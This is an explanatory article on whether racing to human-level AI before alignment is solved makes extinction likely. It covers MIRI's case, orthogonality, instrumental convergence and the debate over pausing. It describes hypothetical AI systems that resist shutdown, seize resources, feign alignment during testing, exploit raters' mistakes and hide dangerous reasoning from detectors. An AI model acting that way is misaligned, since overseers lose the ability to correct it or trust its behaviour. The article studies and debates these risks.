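# Does a race to human-level AI before alignment is solved make extinction likely?

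## The argument and the terms it uses

Since the early 2000s, some researchers have argued that a race to build human-level artificial intelligence (AI) will probably end in human extinction. In such a race, each developer gains from finishing first, so pausing to work on safety puts it at a disadvantage. These researchers expect the first human-level system to determine what happens to everyone else, and they think building it will take less time than learning how to give it goals acceptable to people. The argument developed at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), chiefly in the writing of its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

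### Terms

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) is a review of the forecasting literature. The definitions it lists include a system that does most economically valuable work at human level, one that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person, and a much stricter one that matches the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. Forecasts of when AI will match a typical worker and when it will match top experts can therefore differ by years without contradicting each other.

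*A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI models on adapted human psychological tests in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with strong results on knowledge and very weak ones on storing long-term memories. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the human standard as a basis for theory, since people differ enormously in schooling, culture and tools, and no human is competent at everything. This is a fair objection to the definition, but it need not undermine the race argument, because a system with uneven abilities would be enough for that argument if its strengths included AI research and planning.

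Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that it could set its own goals. The race argument does not depend on this ability, because a system that keeps a badly chosen goal is dangerous enough.

Capability is what a system is able to do, whatever its goals. Alignment is getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are and nobody is watching. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives an example that shows how a system can be capable without being aligned. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. A system that gives him box A does exactly what he asked, but he doesn't get the diamond. More capability doesn't help Fred if it only makes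 the system faster at delivering the box he asked for.

A safe goal structure is a design that keeps a system's goals harmless to people as the system becomes more capable. In the early literature, the term for this is "Friendly AI".

### Two background ideas

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as two axes along which possible minds can vary freely. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a machine could have that skill even if its only aim were to count the grains of sand on a beach. Such skill might not lead the machine to see that its goal is pointless. Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine might plan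 superbly and still lack whatever faculty grasps them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers a machine that makes paperclips and wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its goal is still to make paperclips while it decides, so it judges the switch by how many paperclips would result, and it declines.

Most goals give a system reason to gain resources and to stay switched on. In a 2008 conference talk, available online as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that unless its designers take great care, a chess robot will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources. Omohundro (2016) gives a simple reason in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, which is that a robot with its power off plays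 no chess. Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists survival, resources, information, self-improvement and open options among these aims, and groups most of them under the heading of power. None of this requires malice. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) point out in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that people need scarce resources to live, and that a superintelligent system might find other uses for the same energy.

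There is also a mathematical version of the second idea. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left, or shut itself down. The right-hand room gives it more power over what happens next than the left-hand one, and shutdown gives it least of all. A reward function is a rule that scores each state the agent can reach. Write P(act) for the probability that an act is the best one available. Then, however heavily the agent discounts later rewards,

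P(right) ≥ P(left) ≥ P(shutdown)

holds for most reward functions. Shutdown comes last because it is a state that leads only back to itself, so it closes off every other reward, and only a rather particular reward function makes that the best choice. The weak point, for anyone applying this to real systems, is the word "most". Developers do not draw reward functions at random, and the theorem leaves open which ones their training will produce.

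Both ideas are weaker than they may sound. Orthogonality is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that any given pairing of mind and goal is easy to build. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* argues for a more practical version of the thesis, that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they build directly or indirectly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) denies that intelligence can realistically be separated from values, because organisms evolved to learn what they need to survive and flourish, so their intelligence has values built into it. That may well be true of animals, but it would count against the race argument only if machines acquired values friendly to people in a similar way. On the second idea, *Revisiting the shutdown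 problem* (2026) objects that the usefulness of self-preservation does not imply catastrophic resistance to shutdown without strong further premises, which still need to be stated precisely and supported.

### From *Creating Friendly AI* to the "Scary Idea"

In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) gave the first long treatment. It set out to design "benevolent goal architectures" for an AI that would help people and not harm them, however far its abilities exceeded theirs. That ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed. Yudkowsky called for the caution of an engineer who designs a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. For AI, this meant assuming that the system goes from its starting point to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it has advanced nanotechnology, and that its makers must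 "get it right the first time", with no error they cannot recover from. Yudkowsky also thought a very fast rise was the most likely outcome, in which case the first AI to improve itself past human level would have, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power over the world.

Yudkowsky divided the problem of designing a Friendly AI into three parts. Content is getting a particular decision right, acquisition is being able to learn what is right, and structure is wanting to learn it. He held that only structure was unique to Friendly AI, and that a system with a good structure could correct its programmers' mistakes about the other two.

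The 2001 text is surprisingly hopeful about how much work Friendliness would take. Yudkowsky predicted that even an all-out project would spend at least ten times fewer programmer-hours on Friendliness than on the rest of the AI, so a careful team would lose little ground to a careless one. But cheaper computing lowers the skill needed to build an AI and does nothing obvious to lower the skill needed to make it Friendly. The prediction would fail with enough computing power, because developers could then breed an AI by directed evolution instead of designing it. Friendliness would become the main drain on their time, and any project that cheated on it would finish ahead. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity might get through that with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". Developers today train their systems with vast amounts of computing power instead of writing the behaviour by hand, which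 looks much more like the pessimistic case.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay from 2008, Yudkowsky writes that he realised in late 2002 that his earlier plans, so far as they made sense at all, would have been lethal. By 2004 he was describing the destruction of humanity as the "easier problem", because it takes only a few working techniques, used by people who need not understand why they work. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) described how this might happen in good faith. Human minds are a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and researchers who assemble an AI from parts they poorly understand may still feel sure that it will be friendly.

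The race entered the argument as an objection from AI builders, who kept telling Yudkowsky that if he stopped to work on safety, projects with no interest in it would beat him. He replied in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that the problem does not get easier because one's rivals are worse at it: "I was not being graded on a curve." Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, answered in the comments that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it before building was unlikely to finish first. He advised making the first powerful system as safe as possible, since that was probably the one that would matter.

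By 2010 the Institute was making the point itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence before anyone had adequate safety measures, and that an AI arms race might be "won by the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed". They declined to predict whether the outcome would be good or bad.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had held the title of Director of Research at the Institute, was less shy about stating the prediction, though only in order to dispute it. In a 2010 essay on the website of the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, Goertzel called it the "Scary Idea": pressing on towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He had found no clear argument for this anywhere, so he assembled one from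 what people at the Institute seemed to believe:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift into having little or no respect for them.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself enormously and people have little hope of stopping it.
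- A hard takeoff from anything other than a provably Friendly design very probably produces a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the reasoning sound if one accepts the premises, most of which he did not.

### The five premises

Goertzel's version contains no race. It applies to a lone inventor just as much as to ten competing companies. Adding the competition that worried the Institute, and Legg's point about timing, gives the fuller argument:

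1. Human-level AI is coming, and several developers are racing to build it.
2. The first to arrive decides the outcome for everyone.
3. Racing makes developers cut safety.
4. Alignment takes longer than capability, so the first system will be unaligned.
5. An unaligned system of that power probably kills everyone.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold. If human-level AI is not coming, it poses no danger, and if only one developer is trying to build it, that developer can wait (premise 1). If the first system does not settle the outcome, other people with other systems may be able to contain the disaster a bad one causes (premise 2). If competition does not weaken safety work, a developer who could build the system but not yet align it would hold off (premise 3). If alignment is solved in time, the winner of the race has a safe design to use (premise 4). If an unaligned system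 would take control or wreck economies but leave people alive, the result would be terrible but not extinction (premise 5).

Premise 4 is that the date at which somebody can build human-level AI (C) comes before the date at which somebody knows how to align it (A). This is a claim about timing, not about how difficult alignment is in absolute terms, which is one of several other things people mean when they call it "harder". Needing two more years of alignment work could be fatal if human-level AI were one year away and nobody would wait, but needing thirty would be no obstacle if human-level AI were forty years away. A pause delays C, and more or better safety research brings A forward. Premise 3 implies that a developer in a race will refuse to wait from C until A, so the word "so" in premise 4 implicitly depends on premise 3.

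The conclusion depends on all five premises, so moderate doubts about each one compound. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance, granting the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8^5). At 95% each, it is about 77%. Two people who find every premise plausible can therefore reach very different estimates. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out other ways extinction could happen even if one of the premises is false.

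People who regard extinction as the default outcome, such as Yudkowsky, accept all five premises. Those who think the difficulty of alignment is still unknown do not consider premise 4 settled, but they accept premise 3 and worry that moving fast leaves little room for error. Critics who think the argument fails reject premise 2 most often, because they expect AI to advance gradually enough for people to correct its faults. Some also reject premises 4 and 5.

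## The view that extinction is the default outcome

Researchers at MIRI accept all five premises and don't expect luck to prevent extinction. *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's summary of the case for general readers, calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not halt development. The institute's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. "Default" refers to what happens if developers carry on much as they are. It does not mean that nobody could ever build a safe superintelligence. In the 2006 draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem has a solution and that nobody will get around to finding it in time.

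The case developed over nearly two decades. Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from the methods developers now use. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, then wrote a book for the public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say it comes closer than anything else to "a canonical case for AI doom". A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the book's central thesis unproven because the book cannot establish how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system.

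Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for success. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that he would accept a powerful, useful system with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people, and that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He does not require perfect agreement with human values or mathematical proof, whereas in Goertzel's "Scary Idea" only a provably safe design would be acceptable. He expects developers to miss even this target, and most of the case consists of reasons to think alignment will lag behind capability no matter who does the work.

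### Harmless goals are a small target

The orthogonality thesis holds that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. MIRI adds that very few of those goals leave room for people. A system whose goal has nothing to do with humans would still have uses for the land, energy and materials they live on. Giving a system only some human values may not help much either, since it could sacrifice the rest in pursuing them. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that the system's goals will match human values. MIRI rejects the argument that the odds must be about even because nobody knows what an AI would want. It compares this to a lottery ticket, which either wins or loses but doesn't have a 50% chance of winning.

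Yudkowsky makes a similar point using a Toyota Corolla. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange its atoms would produce a working car, and Corollas exist because designers aim for one that works. He argues that a friendly AI would also have to be designed deliberately.

But working minds are also a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of code, and developers keep finding more capable ones. The rarity of good goals therefore can't explain by itself why alignment should lag behind ability. The argument also depends on MIRI's view that the search developers use leads to good goals less reliably than it leads to ability.

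### Training acts on behaviour

Developers train a modern AI model instead of writing its goals by hand. They set up a neural network with a vast number of adjustable values, score its outputs with a formula called a loss function, and run an algorithm that adjusts the values to improve the score. MIRI describes such systems as "grown". The score depends only on the network's outputs, so different internal goals that would lead to the same outputs during training get the same score, and nothing in the procedure selects the goal the developers intended.

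In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky uses a story about the US Army to illustrate how test data can share a flaw with the training data and so fail to reveal it. Researchers trained a network on fifty photographs of camouflaged tanks and fifty of empty forest. The network correctly sorted all of another hundred photographs they had kept back, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers' tank photographs came from cloudy days and their forest photographs from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admits that the story may be apocryphal. It still illustrates the problem, but it isn't evidence of how often the problem occurs.

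Yudkowsky was criticising a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted to train simple machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then build more intelligent machines that valued what the simple ones had learned. Yudkowsky argues that while such a machine is weak, it can score well only by making people smile, but that a superintelligent one might score better by covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tanks does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general. His design also used people's expressions of agreement to correct the machine's definition of happiness.

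Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would act on what its makers meant only if they had designed its goals to give weight to their intentions. He agrees with the objection that it might know what they meant, but says that knowing would not be enough. If they tried to do this with the goal "maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code", the system might rewrite the programmers' brains.

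The main real example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but humans did not end up with that as their goal. They acquired a taste for sweet and fatty food, which used to be a good guide to nutrition, then invented junk food. They also invented contraception. *AGI Ruin* treats this as the only known case in which an outside process of selection produced a general intelligence. It shows that an intelligence can end up with different goals from the one selection favoured, but a single case is thin support for a general rule, and MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection.

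MIRI has the same worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards answers they would rate highly. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns that certain behaviour brings certain results, but it does not come to share your wish to stay alive. If you forget to feed it, the training may fail.

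### Wrong beliefs lower the score, but wrong goals may not

Suppose developers train two systems to design bridges. One has a mistaken idea of how strong steel is. Its bridges collapse in simulation, its score falls, and training corrects the mistake. The other understands steel but has learned to seek the inspectors' approval rather than to design sound bridges. As long as the inspectors can spot a bad bridge, the system can win their approval only by designing a good one, so its score stays high and training doesn't correct its goal. That goal becomes a problem once the system can design a bad bridge that fools the inspectors.

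*AGI Ruin* argues more generally that there is roughly one right answer about what the world is like, and reality "hits back" at a system that gets it wrong, but there is no single right answer about what to want. A goal can fit every case in training and differ from the intended one everywhere else without making any prediction fail. Yudkowsky also thinks that general ability has a fairly simple core, which training can find, and that alignment has nothing comparable. He concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far". His example is again humans, whose abilities helped their ancestors survive on Earth and later took people to the Moon, while their attachment to reproduction, never very exact, did not generalize as far.

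Human ratings add to the problem because raters make predictable mistakes. A system that learns to predict their ratings very accurately must also learn their mistakes, and can then exploit them to raise its score. Yudkowsky argues that if developers look inside the network and penalise the dangerous reasoning they detect, the training produces some better reasoning and some dangerous reasoning that the detector misses.

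This is probably the most important of the five reasons, since it explains how the same training could produce both great ability and a wrong goal. Its strength depends on how long the wrong goal stays hidden. A system that tries to deceive its inspectors before it is good at deception will fail, and training will then discourage further attempts. Experiments are needed to determine whether this teaches the system to be honest or to hide better.

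### No second attempt

AI developers, like other engineers, usually learn from failure. MIRI thinks this works only while a system is too weak to do irreparable harm. In *AGI Ruin*, the "first critical try" is the first time anyone runs a system that would kill everybody if it were unaligned. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems first. But he thinks practically all of the danger comes from having to apply those lessons to a system that differs from all the ones they studied, with no chance to correct a fatal error.

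The most troubling difference is that a weak system has no real chance of taking over. MIRI compares testing it to giving someone power in a board game, where they know you are watching, to decide whether to trust them with great power. Someone who would abuse real power has good reason to behave well in the game.

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable AI systems to deceive their developers by deliberately appearing aligned. Lacking better information, he guesses that this problem comes about halfway through the order in which the problems of superintelligence first appear, so around half of them would appear only after systems had begun to deceive the people testing them. He presents this figure as a placeholder. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them faithfully, and find remedies that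 still work on a much more capable system.

The other worry is how fast an AI would improve once it could improve itself. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky describes how Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 by adding layers of graphite and uranium. When each fission triggered an average of 1.0006 others, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons emerge about ten seconds late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky concludes that the pace of AI research is a poor guide to the speed of self-improvement. Fermi had also calculated in advance which layer would make the reactor critical, and nobody can calculate the equivalent threshold for AI.

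A slower rise in AI capabilities would give developers longer to study weak systems, but there would still be a first system able to kill everyone. Tests on earlier systems can't fully establish that this one is safe. MIRI's conclusion that the attempt to align it will probably fail also depends on its claims about hidden goals and deception.

*AGI Ruin* also argues that there is a deadline, because other developers will soon be able to build the same thing. Yudkowsky thinks that having only one try or having a deadline would each be a terrifying challenge by historical standards, even alone, and he expects humanity to face both at once.

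### Money buys capability more easily than alignment

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky argues that better hardware lets researchers build an AI with less understanding of it, and that there is no obvious reason it should help them align one. Natural selection is the extreme case, because it produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error and with no understanding at all. He writes that it is acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendly AI, or to succeed at both, but fatal to succeed at AI and fail at Friendly AI. Better hardware makes that fatal combination easier to reach.

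Yudkowsky doubts that paying more researchers would solve alignment, and thinks a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise". A company that spends more on capability can test whether the new model solves the problem, but alignment research has no equivalent test, at least for systems that do not yet exist. In *AGI Ruin*, he complains that most people in the field choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and then publish a paper claiming success.

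In 2025 MIRI made much the same judgement about a well-funded crash programme. Whoever ran it would need to recognise the few experts able to reject a fatal proposal, among many people with strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own ideas, to themselves as well as to regulators. The programme would also have to let those experts reject every proposal if none was good enough. MIRI notes that in July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, admitting that the work needed new scientific breakthroughs, and disbanded the team ten months later. Commercial incentives discourage such caution. *Deadly by Default*, a personal version of the case by a MIRI employee who writes as homosabiens, begins with the money that draws developers towards superintelligence.

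If MIRI is right, spending speeds up the arrival of human-level AI (C) much more than it speeds up the solution to alignment (A). Of the five reasons, this one relies most on opinion, because it depends on what Yudkowsky and his colleagues think of other people's research.

### Why it does not matter who wins

MIRI rejects the assumption that whoever wins the AI race will control what they have built. Many people who worry about AI make this assumption. They worry mainly about who will control AI, and would like a careful company to beat a careless one, or a democracy to beat a dictatorship. MIRI responds that "the ASI has you", using its abbreviation for artificial superintelligence. It compares a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to a suicide bomb that goes off at an unpredictable time and kills its makers along with everyone else.

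Good intentions do not help much, because they affect only which goal developers try to give the system. MIRI separates choosing the right goal, called outer alignment, from getting any chosen goal into the system, called inner alignment. It considers both unsolved and inner alignment the more fundamental. If developers cannot reliably install a goal, the system ends up pursuing something they did not want, whatever their intentions. MIRI says developers are not on track for a "be careful what you wish for" disaster, because they are so far from being able to give a system the goal they choose. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky likens AI developers to bridge builders who argue about keeping the bridge and its pot of gold in the right hands but never ask how strong the steel has to be.

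Helping the most trustworthy developer go faster could make everyone safer if the winner would control the system. If nobody would control it, as MIRI expects, that help only leaves less time for alignment. A developer who fully agreed with MIRI would see nothing to gain by winning, so those who keep racing presumably disagree or believe their own attempt would be less dangerous than a rival's.

### Pressure to stop everyone else

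A developer that somehow built a safe system first would still be in danger from its competitors' systems. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms spreads. If the leader does nothing with its system, one of the others will sooner or later build an unsafe one. This puts the leader under pressure to use its short lead to stop everybody else, which Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs. He says he does not advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power such an act would take.

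A developer would still need to solve alignment before using its AI for a pivotal act, meaning one that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky argues that a system too weak to be dangerous would not prevent a rival from building a dangerous one six months later. A system strong enough to prevent this would have to work out things its makers could not, and act on them against people who did not want to be stopped. Such a system could also kill everyone, so the developer must already have aligned it. The developer could not rely on trial and error, because it would not get a thousand failed attempts at an act such as destroying the world's chips. It could not rely on checking the plan first either, because if it could foresee all the plan's effects, it would hardly need so capable a system to devise it.

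Yudkowsky is certain that no weaker act would be enough. His evidence is mostly that nobody has named one, which is only suggestive. His argument also assumes that ordinary law could not restrain the rivals. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, he had argued that it might if the first AI could not do catastrophic damage by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Governments could then require developers to publish their safety methods, or punish those whose systems caused harm, and people would survive the occasional failure. The pressure towards drastic action is therefore strongest if premise 2 is true and the first system can determine the outcome.

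MIRI's strategy has changed. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought the most plausible strategies were ordinarily "local" ones, in which a small group gathers enough talent and money for a specific task. He considered raising a hundred million dollars hard, but vastly easier than changing world politics, and he would not argue for restrictions on supercomputers. MIRI now calls for a worldwide halt, with tight control over the means of building superintelligence. The change makes sense given MIRI's belief that no group, even a small and well-funded one, can align a system in time.

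### Conditions, and what would change their minds

In *The Problem*, MIRI predicts extinction if superintelligence is built with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". It calls the odds of success extraordinarily low if somebody builds superintelligence within the next decade, and says that alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* says the institute would not be surprised to see superintelligence in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were more than twenty years away. The estimate of over 90% also assumes that governments do not intervene forcefully. Someone could accept all of MIRI's technical claims and still give a much lower figure because they expect governments to act or think superintelligence is a long way off.

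Yudkowsky does not think the difficulty is permanent. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He expects the answers to look simple in hindsight, as earlier answers in AI have. For decades, most neural networks passed their signals through a complicated curve called a sigmoid, until researchers found that simply replacing negative numbers with zero works much better. He also does not claim that human scientists would fail to solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

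MIRI says nobody should build superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. One possible basis for that consensus would be a theory that used a system's behavior in training to predict how it would behave with real power. But MIRI thinks nobody is close to such a theory, and that its decisive test could happen only once, on a system that could take over. Yudkowsky says he does not care which method succeeds, as long as there is justifiable cause to believe the system will not kill everyone.

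Good behaviour from current models would do little to reassure people who hold this view, because a system waiting for its chance would also behave well. This argument is reasonable for systems that are good at deception, but less convincing for weak ones, which MIRI itself describes as relatively bad at deceiving their evaluators. MIRI treats the clumsy deception that researchers found in 2024 as a warning. But if finding such behaviour is evidence that alignment is hard, then looking for it carefully and not finding it must be at least some evidence that it isn't.

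## The view that the difficulty is unknown and speed removes the margin for error

Many researchers who worry about extinction are less confident than MIRI that it is the default outcome. They think that alignment may be solvable, that nobody knows how much work it will take, and that a race leaves too little time to find out. One of them is Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In an October 2026 TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (Irving, 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and says what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

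He has held the underlying view since at least 2024, when he told TIME that alignment was solvable, but that progress was so slow that people could build very powerful systems before learning to control them. He added that AI companies would find it hard to put safety ahead of economic pressure even if they wanted to.

### Irving's even odds

Irving uses the 50% to make the point that several of the most basic debates about AI are still open, and he does not claim that the figure is precise. He does not expect anyone to settle these debates in time to change course. He thinks survival depends on what AI systems can do, what motivates them and how people act.

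Specialists disagree about how hard alignment is. In August 2026, Irving debated Yudkowsky at a conference. According to a transcript by gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving used a hand signal to show strong disagreement. Irving gives even odds of extinction even though he does not think the task is too hard for existing institutions.

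In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Kokotajlo put the chance of an "intelligence explosion" that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. They also disagreed about how well such systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub (2025), calls most current language models pretty well aligned. He says he would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical human, but he is still very worried about future systems.

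MIRI argues that ignorance doesn't justify even odds, using the example of a lottery ticket. That objection has less force against Irving, because he is weighing informed positions he cannot rule out. But the same open debates could support 25% or 75% about as well as 50%. His case for a pause works with any of these figures. If the debates will still be open when the time to decide has passed, waiting for experts to agree means continuing AI development. He therefore wants to pause development now and warns against letting difficult disputes take over urgent discussions.

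### How speed uses up the margin

Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, divides safe development into three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. They are safety progress (developing new levels of capability safely), risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting how dangerous a step is) and capability restraint (holding development back when safety requires it). He calls the span of capability that developers can handle safely at a given time the safety range.

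If nobody knows how hard alignment is, nobody knows exactly how capable an AI system can become before it is unsafe. A developer moving slowly might notice trouble near that limit and stop. A developer in a race increases capability in larger steps and has more to lose by stopping, so it is more likely to go past the limit.

To see what extra time can do, suppose human-level AI is two years away and alignment will take one, three or ten more years, each equally likely.

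| Delay to human-level AI | Time for alignment work | Chance that alignment comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 67% |
| 2 years | 4 years | 33% |
| 7 years | 9 years | 33% |
| 9 years | 11 years | 0% |

In a simple example, the first two years of delay halve the risk and the next five don't reduce it further. Real uncertainty is smoother, but the value of an extra year still depends on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows in advance. People who agree that the difficulty is unknown can therefore disagree about how long a delay is worth having, and about whether to stop first and negotiate afterwards or keep building at a slower pace.

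### The case for stopping first

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland (2026) explains why in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a 1 December 2026 reply to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. Lifland says a pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. Under this proposal, the US would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, such as the one in the project's "AI 2040: Plan A". If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while also trying to slow China down. The aim is to prevent anyone from building AI that could end humanity until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

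A more controversial proposal is for one company to stop alone, which the writer Scott Alexander has attacked under the name "SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a blog post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, gives an economic reason to agree with Alexander. Safety measures such as closer monitoring or a delayed release cost money, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Anthropic had made a similar point in June 2026, warning that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers kept going (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026).

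Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that these objections succeed only against the crudest kind of pause. In his version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals, and offers to adapt it as others join. Its researchers move to alignment and products, so they keep their jobs and the company still has something to sell. If nobody follows, the company resumes training.

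This means that if the pause fails, the company loses only the ground it gave up during the trial. But, as Irving acknowledges, the company would then have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing its rivals, and companies do not usually act on such evidence. A company that wanted to resume could probably find an excuse early in the trial.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there is a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if progress doesn't slow. He argues in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that AI companies should pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise China could steal the most advanced system while its capabilities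 are still growing, and a company that saw its own models going wrong would no longer feel able to slow down. Christiano thinks no current approach on its own has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the rest.

Those who would stop first also argue that pausing by mistake would do less damage than continuing by mistake. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) considers the harm from regulating AI too much to be tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. Grace sees little risk that people would forget to restart something so valuable, and compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

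The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues the reverse in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*. On this view, AI is advancing quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and their confidence will be hard to win back once lost. A pause would then probably become a long AI winter, and never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. But wolajacy accepts that computing power would keep getting cheaper in the long run. That suggests AI research would resume later and more slowly, and a delay is much easier to recover from than extinction.

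### The case for staying at the front

Amodei (2026) starts from a similar uncertainty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so the odds are not fixed. Since many developers can build powerful AI, he thinks it matters a great deal who sets the standard. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

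In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei explained why a careful company should not just stay out of AI development. He argued that if such a company does not build the technology, people lose the benefits, or authoritarian governments end up controlling it. He expects those benefits to include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He also argued that well-built systems would be among the best defences against badly built ones.

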